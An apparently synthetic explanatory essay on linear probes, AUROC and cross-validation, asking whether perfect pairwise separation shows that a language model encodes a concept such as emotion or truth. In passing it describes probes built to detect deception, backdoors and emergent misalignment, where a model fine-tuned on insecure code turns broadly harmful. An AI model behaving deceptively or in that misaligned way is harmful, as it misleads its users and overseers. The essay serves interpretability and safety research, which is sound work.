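# Linear probe AUROC and concept encoding: what perfect pairwise separation of categories does and does not show

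## Linear probes, AUROC and five-fold cross-validation

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its training data, the network's internal activity must contain information about the property that a weighted sum can recover.

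The technique spread through language research in the late 2010s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that looked for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length in the layers of language networks. More recently, researchers have used probes to study safety problems, including deception and hidden backdoors.

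Researchers usually report probe results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUC), where 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. With several categories of text, such as six emotions, they often compute one AUROC for each pair. If all the scores are near 1.0, they often conclude that the network represents the six concepts. Whether that conclusion follows is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what goes into the AUROC.

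### From a text to a single vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the activation or hidden state. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model therefore yields 1,600 vectors, and an ordinary probe takes one vector per text. Most probe studies take it from the residual stream, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes as the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer passes upward. In the four base models of that study, the vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

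The researcher has to choose a layer and a token position. The last token is a popular choice because in most language models each position draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last position has access to the whole text. Another option is to average over several tokens. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, averages over all but the final five tokens of the model's response.

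The choice of layer and token position can change the AUROC substantially. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared four layers and four ways of picking positions on 235 questions that could not be answered from the audio. Averaging over all positions gave an AUROC of 0.466 at layer 8 and 0.707 at layer 32, while using the last prompt position gave 0.73 to 0.77 from layer 16 upward. The paper warns that the best of the sixteen configurations overstates the method's performance. The best layer also differs between models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probed nine models for signs of error in their step-by-step reasoning, and the best layer was a quarter of the way up in one model and almost at the top in another.

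### The probe

The usual probe is logistic regression. It assigns each activation h the score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights, one per entry of h, and b is a learned offset. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up. To turn the score into a probability, the probe applies the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

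Training searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a text with label y (1 for the positive category, 0 for the negative), the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a positive text, the loss is 0.105 if the probe assigns p = 0.9 and 2.303 if it assigns p = 0.1, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the overall loss.

Most studies add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared length of w, which shrinks the weights towards zero. The software library scikit-learn, which many of these studies use, minimises ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses), so a smaller C means stronger shrinkage. When some boundary classifies every training example correctly, lengthening w always lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found that the training examples in an image network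 were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts they tried.

Researchers have not agreed on a value of C. Tsatsos keeps the library's default of 1, *Hidden Error Awareness* uses 0.1, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) chooses its penalty by an inner round of cross-validation. Many researchers first standardise each entry of h by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, fits the probe to the raw vector. The loss function seems to matter less. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), logistic regression and a classifier trained with the hinge loss gave nearly the same direction and nearly the same ranking of the texts.

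The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to w get the same score, however far apart they are. A probe therefore reduces thousands of dimensions to one number per text, and AUROC is computed from those numbers.

### AUROC as a ranking probability

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With N⁺ positives and N⁻ negatives, there are N⁺ × N⁻ pairs to compare, and AUROC is the share in which the positive scores higher, with each tie counted as half. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) includes this tie rule in its formula.

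Suppose a probe gives three positive texts the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negative texts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Negative 0.7 | Negative 0.3 | Negative 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.9 | win | win | win |
| Positive 0.8 | win | win | win |
| Positive 0.4 | loss | win | win |

The positives win eight comparisons out of nine, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889.

AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives scoring above a threshold against the share of negatives scoring above it, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve equals the probability just computed.

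AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how accurate a probe is at any particular threshold. If a probe scores three positive texts at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 and three negative texts at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, every positive outranks every negative and the AUROC is 1.0. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels all six texts negative and misclassifies the three positives. A threshold of 0.25 would classify all six correctly.

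A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. On toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34%, although the probes still had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 there. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors that a model's own confidence misses, sets the threshold in a separate step, using held-out scores to calibrate it.

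AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so it does not measure the margin between the classes. If the lowest positive scores 0.501 and the highest negative scores 0.500, the AUROC is 1.0, the same as if they scored 0.99 and 0.01. This also means that AUROC does not depend on how a researcher scaled the probe's output, and that it is much less sensitive than accuracy to unequal class sizes. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin-lesion images, uses AUROC because its classes are unequal, with about 2.2 images of one class for each image of the other.

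### How separation translates into AUROC

A formula from signal detection theory connects AUROC to the distance between two groups. Assume that the positive and the negative scores each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and that their means lie d' standard deviations apart. Draw one score from each group and subtract the negative from the positive. The difference is also normal. Its mean is d'σ, and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of the two draws add. The positive wins whenever the difference exceeds zero, which happens with probability

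AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Under the same assumptions, and with classes of equal size, the best threshold lies halfway between the means and yields an accuracy of Φ(d'/2).

| Separation d' | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 93.3% |
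| 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.4% |

Moving the groups from one standard deviation apart to two adds 0.16 to the AUROC, while moving them from four to five adds only 0.002. Because of this ceiling effect, large differences in separation barely change an AUROC that is already near 1.0. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.998 can still get more than one text in fifty wrong at its best threshold.

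Tsatsos corrects for this compression by inverting the formula to get d' = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). A probe trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUROC of 0.897 on a model derived from it, against 0.930 for a probe trained on the derived model itself. The difference in AUROC is small, but in units of d' the transferred probe kept only 88% of the available separation. The conversion assumes that scores are normally distributed, and real scores may not be.

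Probes often score close to the maximum AUROC of 1. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, probes tested on the same kind of data they were trained on scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets.

### Stratified five-fold cross-validation

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training texts perfectly and still fail on new ones, so researchers score it on texts that played no part in training. Cross-validation does this while letting every text serve as a test case once. With 100 texts from category A and 100 from category B, the stratified five-fold version runs as follows:

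1. Shuffle the texts within each category and deal them into five folds, so that every fold holds 20 A texts and 20 B texts. "Stratified" refers to these equal proportions.
2. Set fold 1 aside. Train the probe on the other 160 texts, and compute any standardisation from those 160 alone.
3. Score the 40 texts of fold 1 and compute the AUROC from the 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons between an A and a B.
4. Repeat with folds 2 to 5, training a new probe each time.
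5. Report the mean of the five AUROCs, often with their standard deviation.

Assigning texts to folds at random assumes that they are unrelated. If several share a template or a source, the researcher needs grouped folds, which keep related texts in the same fold. For example, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) never splits one protein between the training and test sets.

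Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, closely follow the standard method. They study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, behaves badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six such datasets, asked each resulting model 350 questions, and had another language model rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. At each layer, they then trained logistic regression with C = 1.0 and an L2 penalty to separate answers rated 3 or higher from the rest, and reported the mean AUROC over five stratified folds. They left out any layer with fewer than five examples per class in a fold. This minimum is small, since five examples per class give only 25 pairs and one reversed pair lowers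 that fold's AUROC by 0.04. The AUROCs for harmful behaviour ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95 and peaked around layers 32 to 48. A second set of probes, for whether the model described itself as misaligned, stayed above 0.9 from layer 8 onward.

Some studies, including *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, replace the averaging in step 5 with pooling. They collect all 200 held-out scores and compute one AUROC from the 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. However, only 2,000 of those comparisons fall within a fold. The other 8,000 compare scores from different probes, and those probes may differ in offset and scale.

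For example, the positive text scores 0.9 and the negative 0.6 in fold 1, while the positive scores 0.5 and the negative 0.2 in fold 2. Each fold has an AUROC of 1.0, so the average is also 1.0. Pooling the scores lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the positive from fold 2 scores below the negative from fold 1.

Unequal folds make the problem worse. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* traces it to class proportions that vary between training sets. If a test fold has more than its share of positives, the training set has fewer, so the probe gives lower scores to the fold that is rich in positives. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) therefore calls pooling very risky, but acknowledges that averaged scores vary a lot on small datasets.

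It is less clear how much the choice between pooling predictions and averaging AUROC across folds matters in ordinary use. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which works with eye-movement data, shuffled the labels to remove any real signal. On one problem with unbalanced folds, the pooled AUROC averaged 0.41 instead of 0.5. Balancing the folds mostly removed the bias, and across 565 real estimates the two methods differed by a median of 0.002 and at most 0.051. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* also reports that the two methods perform similarly. The choice is probably minor for stratified folds, but a paper should still state it, because *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz) found that papers and software packages compute AUROC in incompatible ways. A pooled AUROC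 of exactly 1.0 guarantees 1.0 in every fold, but the reverse does not hold.

The standard deviation across folds can also mislead, because any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training texts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) cautions against treating fold results as independent replicates.

### One probe for every pair

AUROC compares two classes, so a researcher with more than two categories can train a separate probe for each pair. For k categories, this takes k(k − 1)/2 probes, or 45 for ten categories. Each probe trains only on texts from its two categories and has its own five-fold cross-validation. If every probe separates its two categories, the set is pairwise separable.

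Pairwise probes show how well each pair of categories can be separated. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) trained a single classifier to sort texts into 28 emotions and acknowledges that pairwise probes would be a stronger test of the finer distinctions. A single summary score over 28 classes can be high even when the classifier largely fails to distinguish two similar emotions, but a table of all 378 pairs would make that failure easy to see.

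A pairwise probe needs to find only some difference between its two categories, and that difference can change from pair to pair. If three categories have activations that vary along a single line, with A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3, one probe can separate B from A perfectly and another can separate B from C perfectly, using opposite directions. A one-versus-rest probe, which sets B against A and C pooled together, can do no better than chance if A and C are the same size, because it ranks B above one of them and below the other. Activation space has thousands of dimensions and is rarely this constrained, but perfect scores on all fifteen pairs still do not guarantee six directions with one concept each. The fifteen results are also not independent, since each category's texts appear in five of them.

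### Three claims that a score may support

Writers move easily from "the probe separates anger from sadness" to "the model represents anger", and from there to "the model acts on its representation of anger". These are different claims:

1. The label is decodable. A linear probe can predict from the activations at a given layer which category a text came from.
2. The concept is specifically encoded. Some representation varies with anger itself, across changes of wording, topic and format, and not with whatever else marks the angry texts.
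3. The model uses the encoding. Later computation depends on that representation, so that altering it would alter what the model does.

A cross-validated AUROC is direct evidence of decodability for texts like those in the dataset. Barez and colleagues accept the use of probes to establish that information is present and to compare layers. They add that a low score does not show that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

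Showing that activations encode a specific concept requires more evidence, because a probe will use anything that predicts the label. For each of several visual concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly flagged as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The second probe had no example of the concept in its training data, yet it detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probe. With texts, one check is a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets the words but none of the activations. Another is to test each probe on concepts other than its own. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this, and its probes scored high on their targets and at chance on unrelated concepts, as expected if the representations are specific.

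A perfect AUROC shows that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the property plays a causal role in the network's task. *Best of both worlds* (2021) trained one small network to detect the orientation of simple images and another to detect their colour. In the orientation network, probes for colour scored a perfect AUROC at all three layers, although colour was irrelevant to the network's output. The colour network kept almost no information about orientation, and probes for orientation scored between 0.51 and 0.59. A property that a network doesn't use may therefore still be present in its activations, but it isn't always.

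## The case for taking a perfect probe score as evidence of encoding

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) describes a common habit among interpretability researchers of saying that a network represents a variable if its hidden states predict that variable. The best argument for this habit has three steps. First, a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, which is too simple to compute most concepts by itself, so the network must have computed them. Second, the probe is scored on texts outside its training data. Third, the network's later layers also take weighted sums of activations, so any information a probe can detect is available to them.

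### Why the network must have done the work

A linear probe can only add up contributions from the entries of an activation, and for some concepts this is a severe limit. Consider two true statements, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan", and two false ones, "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France". Suppose that a linear probe received nothing except which city and which country each statement mentions. Its score would then be one number for the city plus one for the country:

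- true statements: Paris + France, and Tokyo + Japan
- false statements: Paris + Japan, and Tokyo + France

Both rows have the same total. If one true statement outranks both false ones, the other true one must rank below both, and the same holds with true and false swapped. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for any choice of weights. So if a linear probe on a network's activations separates these statements perfectly, the network must already have combined the city with the country.

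Garg's results on a large dataset of such statements agree with this. Text classifiers that used only words and letter sequences reached an accuracy of 0.46, where chance is 0.50.

The argument is weaker when individual words reveal the label. If every angry text contains "furious" and no sad text does, a weighted sum of word counts separates them perfectly, so we learn very little about the network from the probe's simplicity.

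Researchers have several ways to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the activations. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses two of them on concept probes in language models. The first is to compress the activations, to as little as one dimension, and retrain the probe with correspondingly fewer weights. If accuracy hardly falls, it comes from the activations. The second is to train the probe on randomised labels or activations and test it on the original test set, where it should fail.

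Comparing a linear probe with a more powerful one also helps. *PoolBench* (2026) did this in three language models, using a small nonlinear network as the second probe. Both probes scored near 1.0 on easy concepts and near chance on hard ones, many of them syntactic, so not every label produces a near-perfect score. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports almost identical layer-by-layer curves for linear and nonlinear probes across three models and four datasets, and concludes that the models' truthfulness signal is approximately linear. The agreement supports linearity, but it is weaker evidence that the signal concerns truthfulness, because two probes trained on the same labels can pick up the same incidental cue.

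### What five perfect folds exclude

With 20 texts in each of two categories, each of the five folds holds four texts from one category and four from the other. The four positives can occupy the eight places in a ranking in

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways, and only one of these puts all four on top. A random ranking is therefore perfect with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%. If the folds are independent, the probability of five perfect folds is 1/70⁵, which is about 1 in 1.7 billion.

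This figure is only a rough guide because the folds' probes share training texts, so the folds aren't quite independent. But it could be off by a large factor without changing the conclusion. A researcher who tests all fifteen pairs of six emotions at each of 32 layers runs 480 tests, and by the same calculation, the probability of getting even one perfect result by luck is at most about 1 in 3.5 million. With 100 texts per category, a single fold would be enough, because the odds against a random ranking perfectly separating 20 positives from 20 negatives are about 138 billion to one.

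A perfect score on held-out texts also rules out memorisation. A probe that had only memorised its 32 training texts could not rank the other eight better than chance, so it would score around 0.5 on average. This assumes that the held-out texts have no near copies in the training data, which grouped folds are meant to ensure.

The remaining explanation is that the two categories differ in some property that the activations carry and that recurs in new texts. The calculation does not identify this property. The result would be the same 1 in 1.7 billion if the probe separated angry texts from sad ones by their length. Critics of the encoding view argue that such differences explain many perfect scores.

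### Whether later layers can use what the probe finds

In a transformer, each attention layer multiplies the activations by matrices to compute how much weight each earlier token gets and what information to take from it. Each neuron in a feedforward layer then computes a weighted sum of the rescaled activation plus an offset, which has the same form as the probe's score, w·h + b, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. So a neuron in the next layer could respond to any direction that a probe can find, if it had the right weights.

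One reason to prefer linear probes to more powerful ones is that a nonlinear probe might extract something the network would need several more layers to extract. *Activations as Features* (2025), a study of automated essay scoring, presents the usual rationale only as a hope that networks represent concepts as directions.

The weak point in this argument is the step from "could respond" to "does respond". As the previous section described, a network trained to detect orientation can carry perfectly decodable colour information that its output doesn't need. Steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction to the activations and observe the output, also provide evidence. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that adding decodable empathy directions shifted automated empathy scores only partially.

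### Truth probes and the move beyond separability

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), the best-known case for linear truth representations, relies on transfer between datasets as well as separability. Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple true and false statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, some of them negated. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

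Garg found that wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy within the two number datasets, so a near-perfect probe score on those datasets is little evidence of encoding. Transfer to a different dataset is stronger evidence. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons reached only 49% on the Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 97%, so the probes learned something other than wording from the numbers.

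Marks and Tegmark also considered whether their probes might be detecting probable text. They trained more probes to tell likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where true statements are also probable, but fell below chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

Finally, they shifted the activations along a probe's direction and measured the effect on the model's "true" or "false" answers about Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction learned from number comparisons scored only 0.07 for turning false into true and 0.13 for the reverse, although the probe classified such statements with over 95% accuracy. The direction between the average true and average false activations, learned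 from city statements and their negations, scored 0.85 and 0.97. Directions that classify with similar accuracy can evidently have very different effects on the model.

Later work shows why these extra tests are needed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

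The early probes behave as if they detect whether a city and a country belong together, whether the sentence asserts or denies it. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested "close association" as a feature that would behave this way. If that is right, the argument from simplicity succeeds, because the network has combined the city with the country by layer 4. But it has computed their association rather than the truth of the statement, and we cannot distinguish the two using the AUROC on affirmative statements.

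*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on those five types. Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that did well everywhere, so a general direction may still exist, but a researcher can't assume that a probe trained on one dataset has found it.

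### Emotion without emotion words

Emotional texts usually contain emotion words, so a probe that separates "I was devastated" from a neutral sentence may have detected only the word "devastated". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tried to rule this out by removing the emotion words, and the result is probably the best single piece of evidence for interpreting a perfect AUROC as a sign of encoding.

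Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes covering eight emotions, with four vignettes in each of three topic domains per emotion. The grief vignettes concern a bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. One describes a kitchen table laid for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. The vignettes avoid emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states, and a keyword-based sentiment tool found no emotion words in the great majority of them. Another 96 vignettes cover the same domains but are neutral. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from an existing dataset.

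The study used three models from the Llama and Gemma families, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt asked the model to name an emotion and gave two worked examples before the text. The probes used the activation at the colon after the word "Answer".

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, no emotion words |
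|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The probes that separate emotional from neutral text reached their highest AUROC between layers 3 and 6. In the smallest instruct model, the AUROC was 1.000 with or without the two worked examples. So emotion words cannot explain the perfect score.

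Identifying the emotion was harder, with AUROCs 1% to 7% lower than on the texts with emotion words. That range understates the loss because of the ceiling effect. If these were two-class scores, a fall from 0.999 to 0.933 would mean the separation had halved, from about 4.4 standard deviations to 2.1. Keeman compares the eight-class scores with a chance level of 12.5%, but that applies to accuracy, and the chance level for AUROC is 0.5. The study doesn't report scores for individual pairs of emotions, so it is unclear which emotions the probes confuse.

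Keeman also tested transfer. Eight-class probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on those texts. These transfer scores are better evidence for a representation of particular emotions than the within-set scores are, for the same reason that transfer strengthened the case for truth.

### Testing the emotion result

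The probe could have scored 1.000 by detecting vividness rather than emotion, because the emotional vignettes are more vivid than the neutral ones, which Keeman describes as "comparatively flat". To check this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid but unemotional texts of similar length, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. The highest probability was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

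This makes vividness an unlikely explanation, though Keeman ran the check on only one model, Llama-3.2-1B instruct. The 0.999 for the emotional vignettes is also inflated, because the probe was trained on those texts. More importantly, the 24 texts contain no human stakes, conflict, danger or urgency, so a probe that detected "something important is happening to someone" would have passed just as easily. Keeman might reply that this is what emotional significance means, and the study's term, "affect reception", is broad enough to include it, but detecting this is less specific than representing grief.

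The causal experiment supports the same conclusion. Keeman used activation patching to copy activations from the processing of texts with emotion words into the processing of vignettes without them. At the best layer, seven of eight patches succeeded when both texts expressed the same emotion, and all 17 succeeded when the emotions differed. Keeman concludes that the patches transferred a general signal of emotional salience, and that the model derived the particular emotion from the vignette. If so, the model uses a representation of whether a text is emotional, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether it represents grief and rage separately.

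Even that reading is uncertain. According to the caption to the patching results, a patch succeeds when the model's prediction moves towards the emotion of the source text. If Keeman scored the 17 patches this way, they did transfer the identity of the emotion, and the conclusion should be reversed.

The role of topic is also unresolved. Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion resemble each other across domains more than they resemble vignettes about other emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. However, each domain had so few vignettes that, by Keeman's estimate, most of these tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the result is weak evidence either way. One person also wrote every vignette, and no independent panel confirmed that readers would recognise the intended emotions. Keeman's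 organisation, Keido Labs, lists an ongoing follow-up study on separate directions for detection and categorisation.

A month after the first study, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, April 2026) introduced a larger set of texts that deals with some of these problems. It has 192 keyword-free vignettes across six domains, each with a neutral twin that keeps the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one vignette about rage, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund through six withdrawals. In the twin, he looks over the same papers and finds that the fund has grown through six automatic deposits. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

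The design ensures that a probe can't separate the twins by emotion words, but other words still differ. Keeman tested how well standard text tools could use those words to tell the twins apart. VADER, a sentiment tool based mainly on a word list, rated the emotional vignettes as more negative than the neutral ones. Keeman reports the result as a Mann–Whitney U, which counts the pairwise comparisons in which a text from one group scores higher, so dividing it by the 192 × 192 possible comparisons gives an AUROC. VADER's AUROC is 0.69 when the sign is reversed so that more negative texts score higher. The strongly weighted words it detected, such as "death", "died" and "wrong", do not name emotions.

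A more sophisticated tool, a transformer trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments, gave the emotional vignettes an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, against 0.236 for the neutral ones. The AUROC was 0.73. It named the correct emotion only 5.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected by chance, compared with 82.5% on texts with emotion words.

Keeman takes the transformer's result as confirmation that the vignettes convey emotion. This is reasonable, since the classifier is a language model and may be responding to the situations described. The VADER result fits the encoding view less well, because VADER relies on a word list and cannot interpret situations, but its score of 0.69 is far below the probe's 1.000.

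The gap is hard to interpret, however, because Keeman trained the probes on vignettes like the test vignettes but used VADER and the transformer ready-made, so those two couldn't learn which words mark the emotional versions. The AUROC of 1.000 also comes from the earlier set of 96 vignettes, and *AIPsy-Affect* reports no new probe results. A fairer test would be to train a simple word-count classifier on the same vignettes, using the same five folds as the probe. If it also scored close to 1.0, the perfect AUROC would be much weaker evidence that the models encode emotion.

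## The case that perfect pairwise separation does not identify a concept

A network computes its activations from the text, so almost any difference between two sets of texts can leave a trace in the activations. Critics of the encoding view accept that a perfect AUROC shows that the activations carry information separating the two categories, but they object that the score would be the same whatever that information was.

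### Different properties, identical scores

In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects 100 angry texts and 100 sad ones. Every angry text contains an exclamation mark, and no sad text does. A probe that detects only anger and a probe that detects only exclamation marks would both rank every angry text above every sad one, giving each an AUROC of 1.0.

Cross-validation cannot distinguish these probes, because the held-out texts follow the same pattern as the training texts, and so would another 10,000 texts from the same source. The two probes would give different results only on texts that break the pattern, such as angry texts without exclamation marks. When two hypotheses predict the same data, the data can't show which is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

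Few datasets contain such an obvious marker, but a probe can also combine many weak ones. Suppose sixteen surface features, such as sentence length and the number of commas, each separate two categories by one standard deviation. Each alone has an AUROC of 0.76. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the squares of their separations add, so the best weighted sum has a separation of √16 = 4 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.998. A researcher who checked the features one at a time might not notice that together they separate the categories almost perfectly.

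The researcher's choice of comparison texts partly determines how distinct the two categories are. The safety probes that Tsatsos trained on distilled and instruction-tuned models scored 0.713 to 0.871 when the harmless prompts looked harmful. They all scored between 0.944 and 0.998 when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Even on the same texts, two probes with equal scores may detect different things. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* concludes that probes with similar AUROCs may capture different aspects of what makes a question rhetorical.

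### The text already contains the label

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put a related objection in mathematical form. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which for a label T and a representation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. With two equally common categories, H(T) is one bit.

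No function of a piece of data can carry more information about a label than the data itself (the data-processing inequality). The activations R are a function of the sentence S, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, which they consider mild because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal.

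If a probe separates anger from sadness perfectly, the activations carry the full bit of information about the label. The text also carried that bit before the network processed it, as expected, since a human reader can tell the texts apart too. We therefore learn nothing about the network from finding the information in its activations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representations.

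Their experiments show how much of a probe's success can come from individual words. They compared a multilingual version of the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's advantage was at most 12%.

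These estimates are imperfect. In some languages, BERT appeared to carry less information than fastText, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating such quantities from finite data. Parts of speech are also unusually easy to guess from single words, whereas a concept such as deception may depend far more on context.

The usual reply is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. A network may rearrange the information in a sentence so that a weighted sum can find what previously required a complicated computation. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. In a footnote, they name one candidate, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

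Xu and colleagues measure the information that a limited observer can use. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information from X about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V can achieve with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

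An encrypted message, for example, carries as much ordinary information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot decrypt the message can use almost none of that information. Decryption raises the usable information, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. A network's layers can raise usable information in the same way.

This definition agrees with the encoding view on the four statements about Paris and Tokyo in the previous section. A logistic regression given only the city and the country gets zero bits about whether the statement is true. If a probe on the activations separates the statements perfectly, it can get the full bit, which the network has supplied. But when a word such as "furious" reveals the label, a logistic regression on word counts already gets the full bit, and the activations can add nothing.

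The more relevant quantity is therefore what the activations add to simple features of the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information that measures what a representation offers about a label beyond what another variable provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead limits the data available for learning the task. By that standard, a representation that lets a probe succeed after 20 examples is better than one that requires 20,000.

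Usable information is a good answer to Pimentel and colleagues because it explains how a network can contribute something even though the text already contains all the information. But it doesn't solve the identification problem. A network can make a text's format or source easier to extract, as well as its anger. If format tracks the label, making either format or anger easier to extract raises the usable information about the label. Experiments have found probes that rely on format.

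### How much a perfect score should change one's mind

A defender of the encoding view could reply that, by this objection's standard, no finite experiment could show that a network encodes a concept, because any two sets of texts differ in countless ways. This is a fair point against anyone who demands certainty. Critics can answer it by asking how probable a perfect score would be if the network did not encode the concept.

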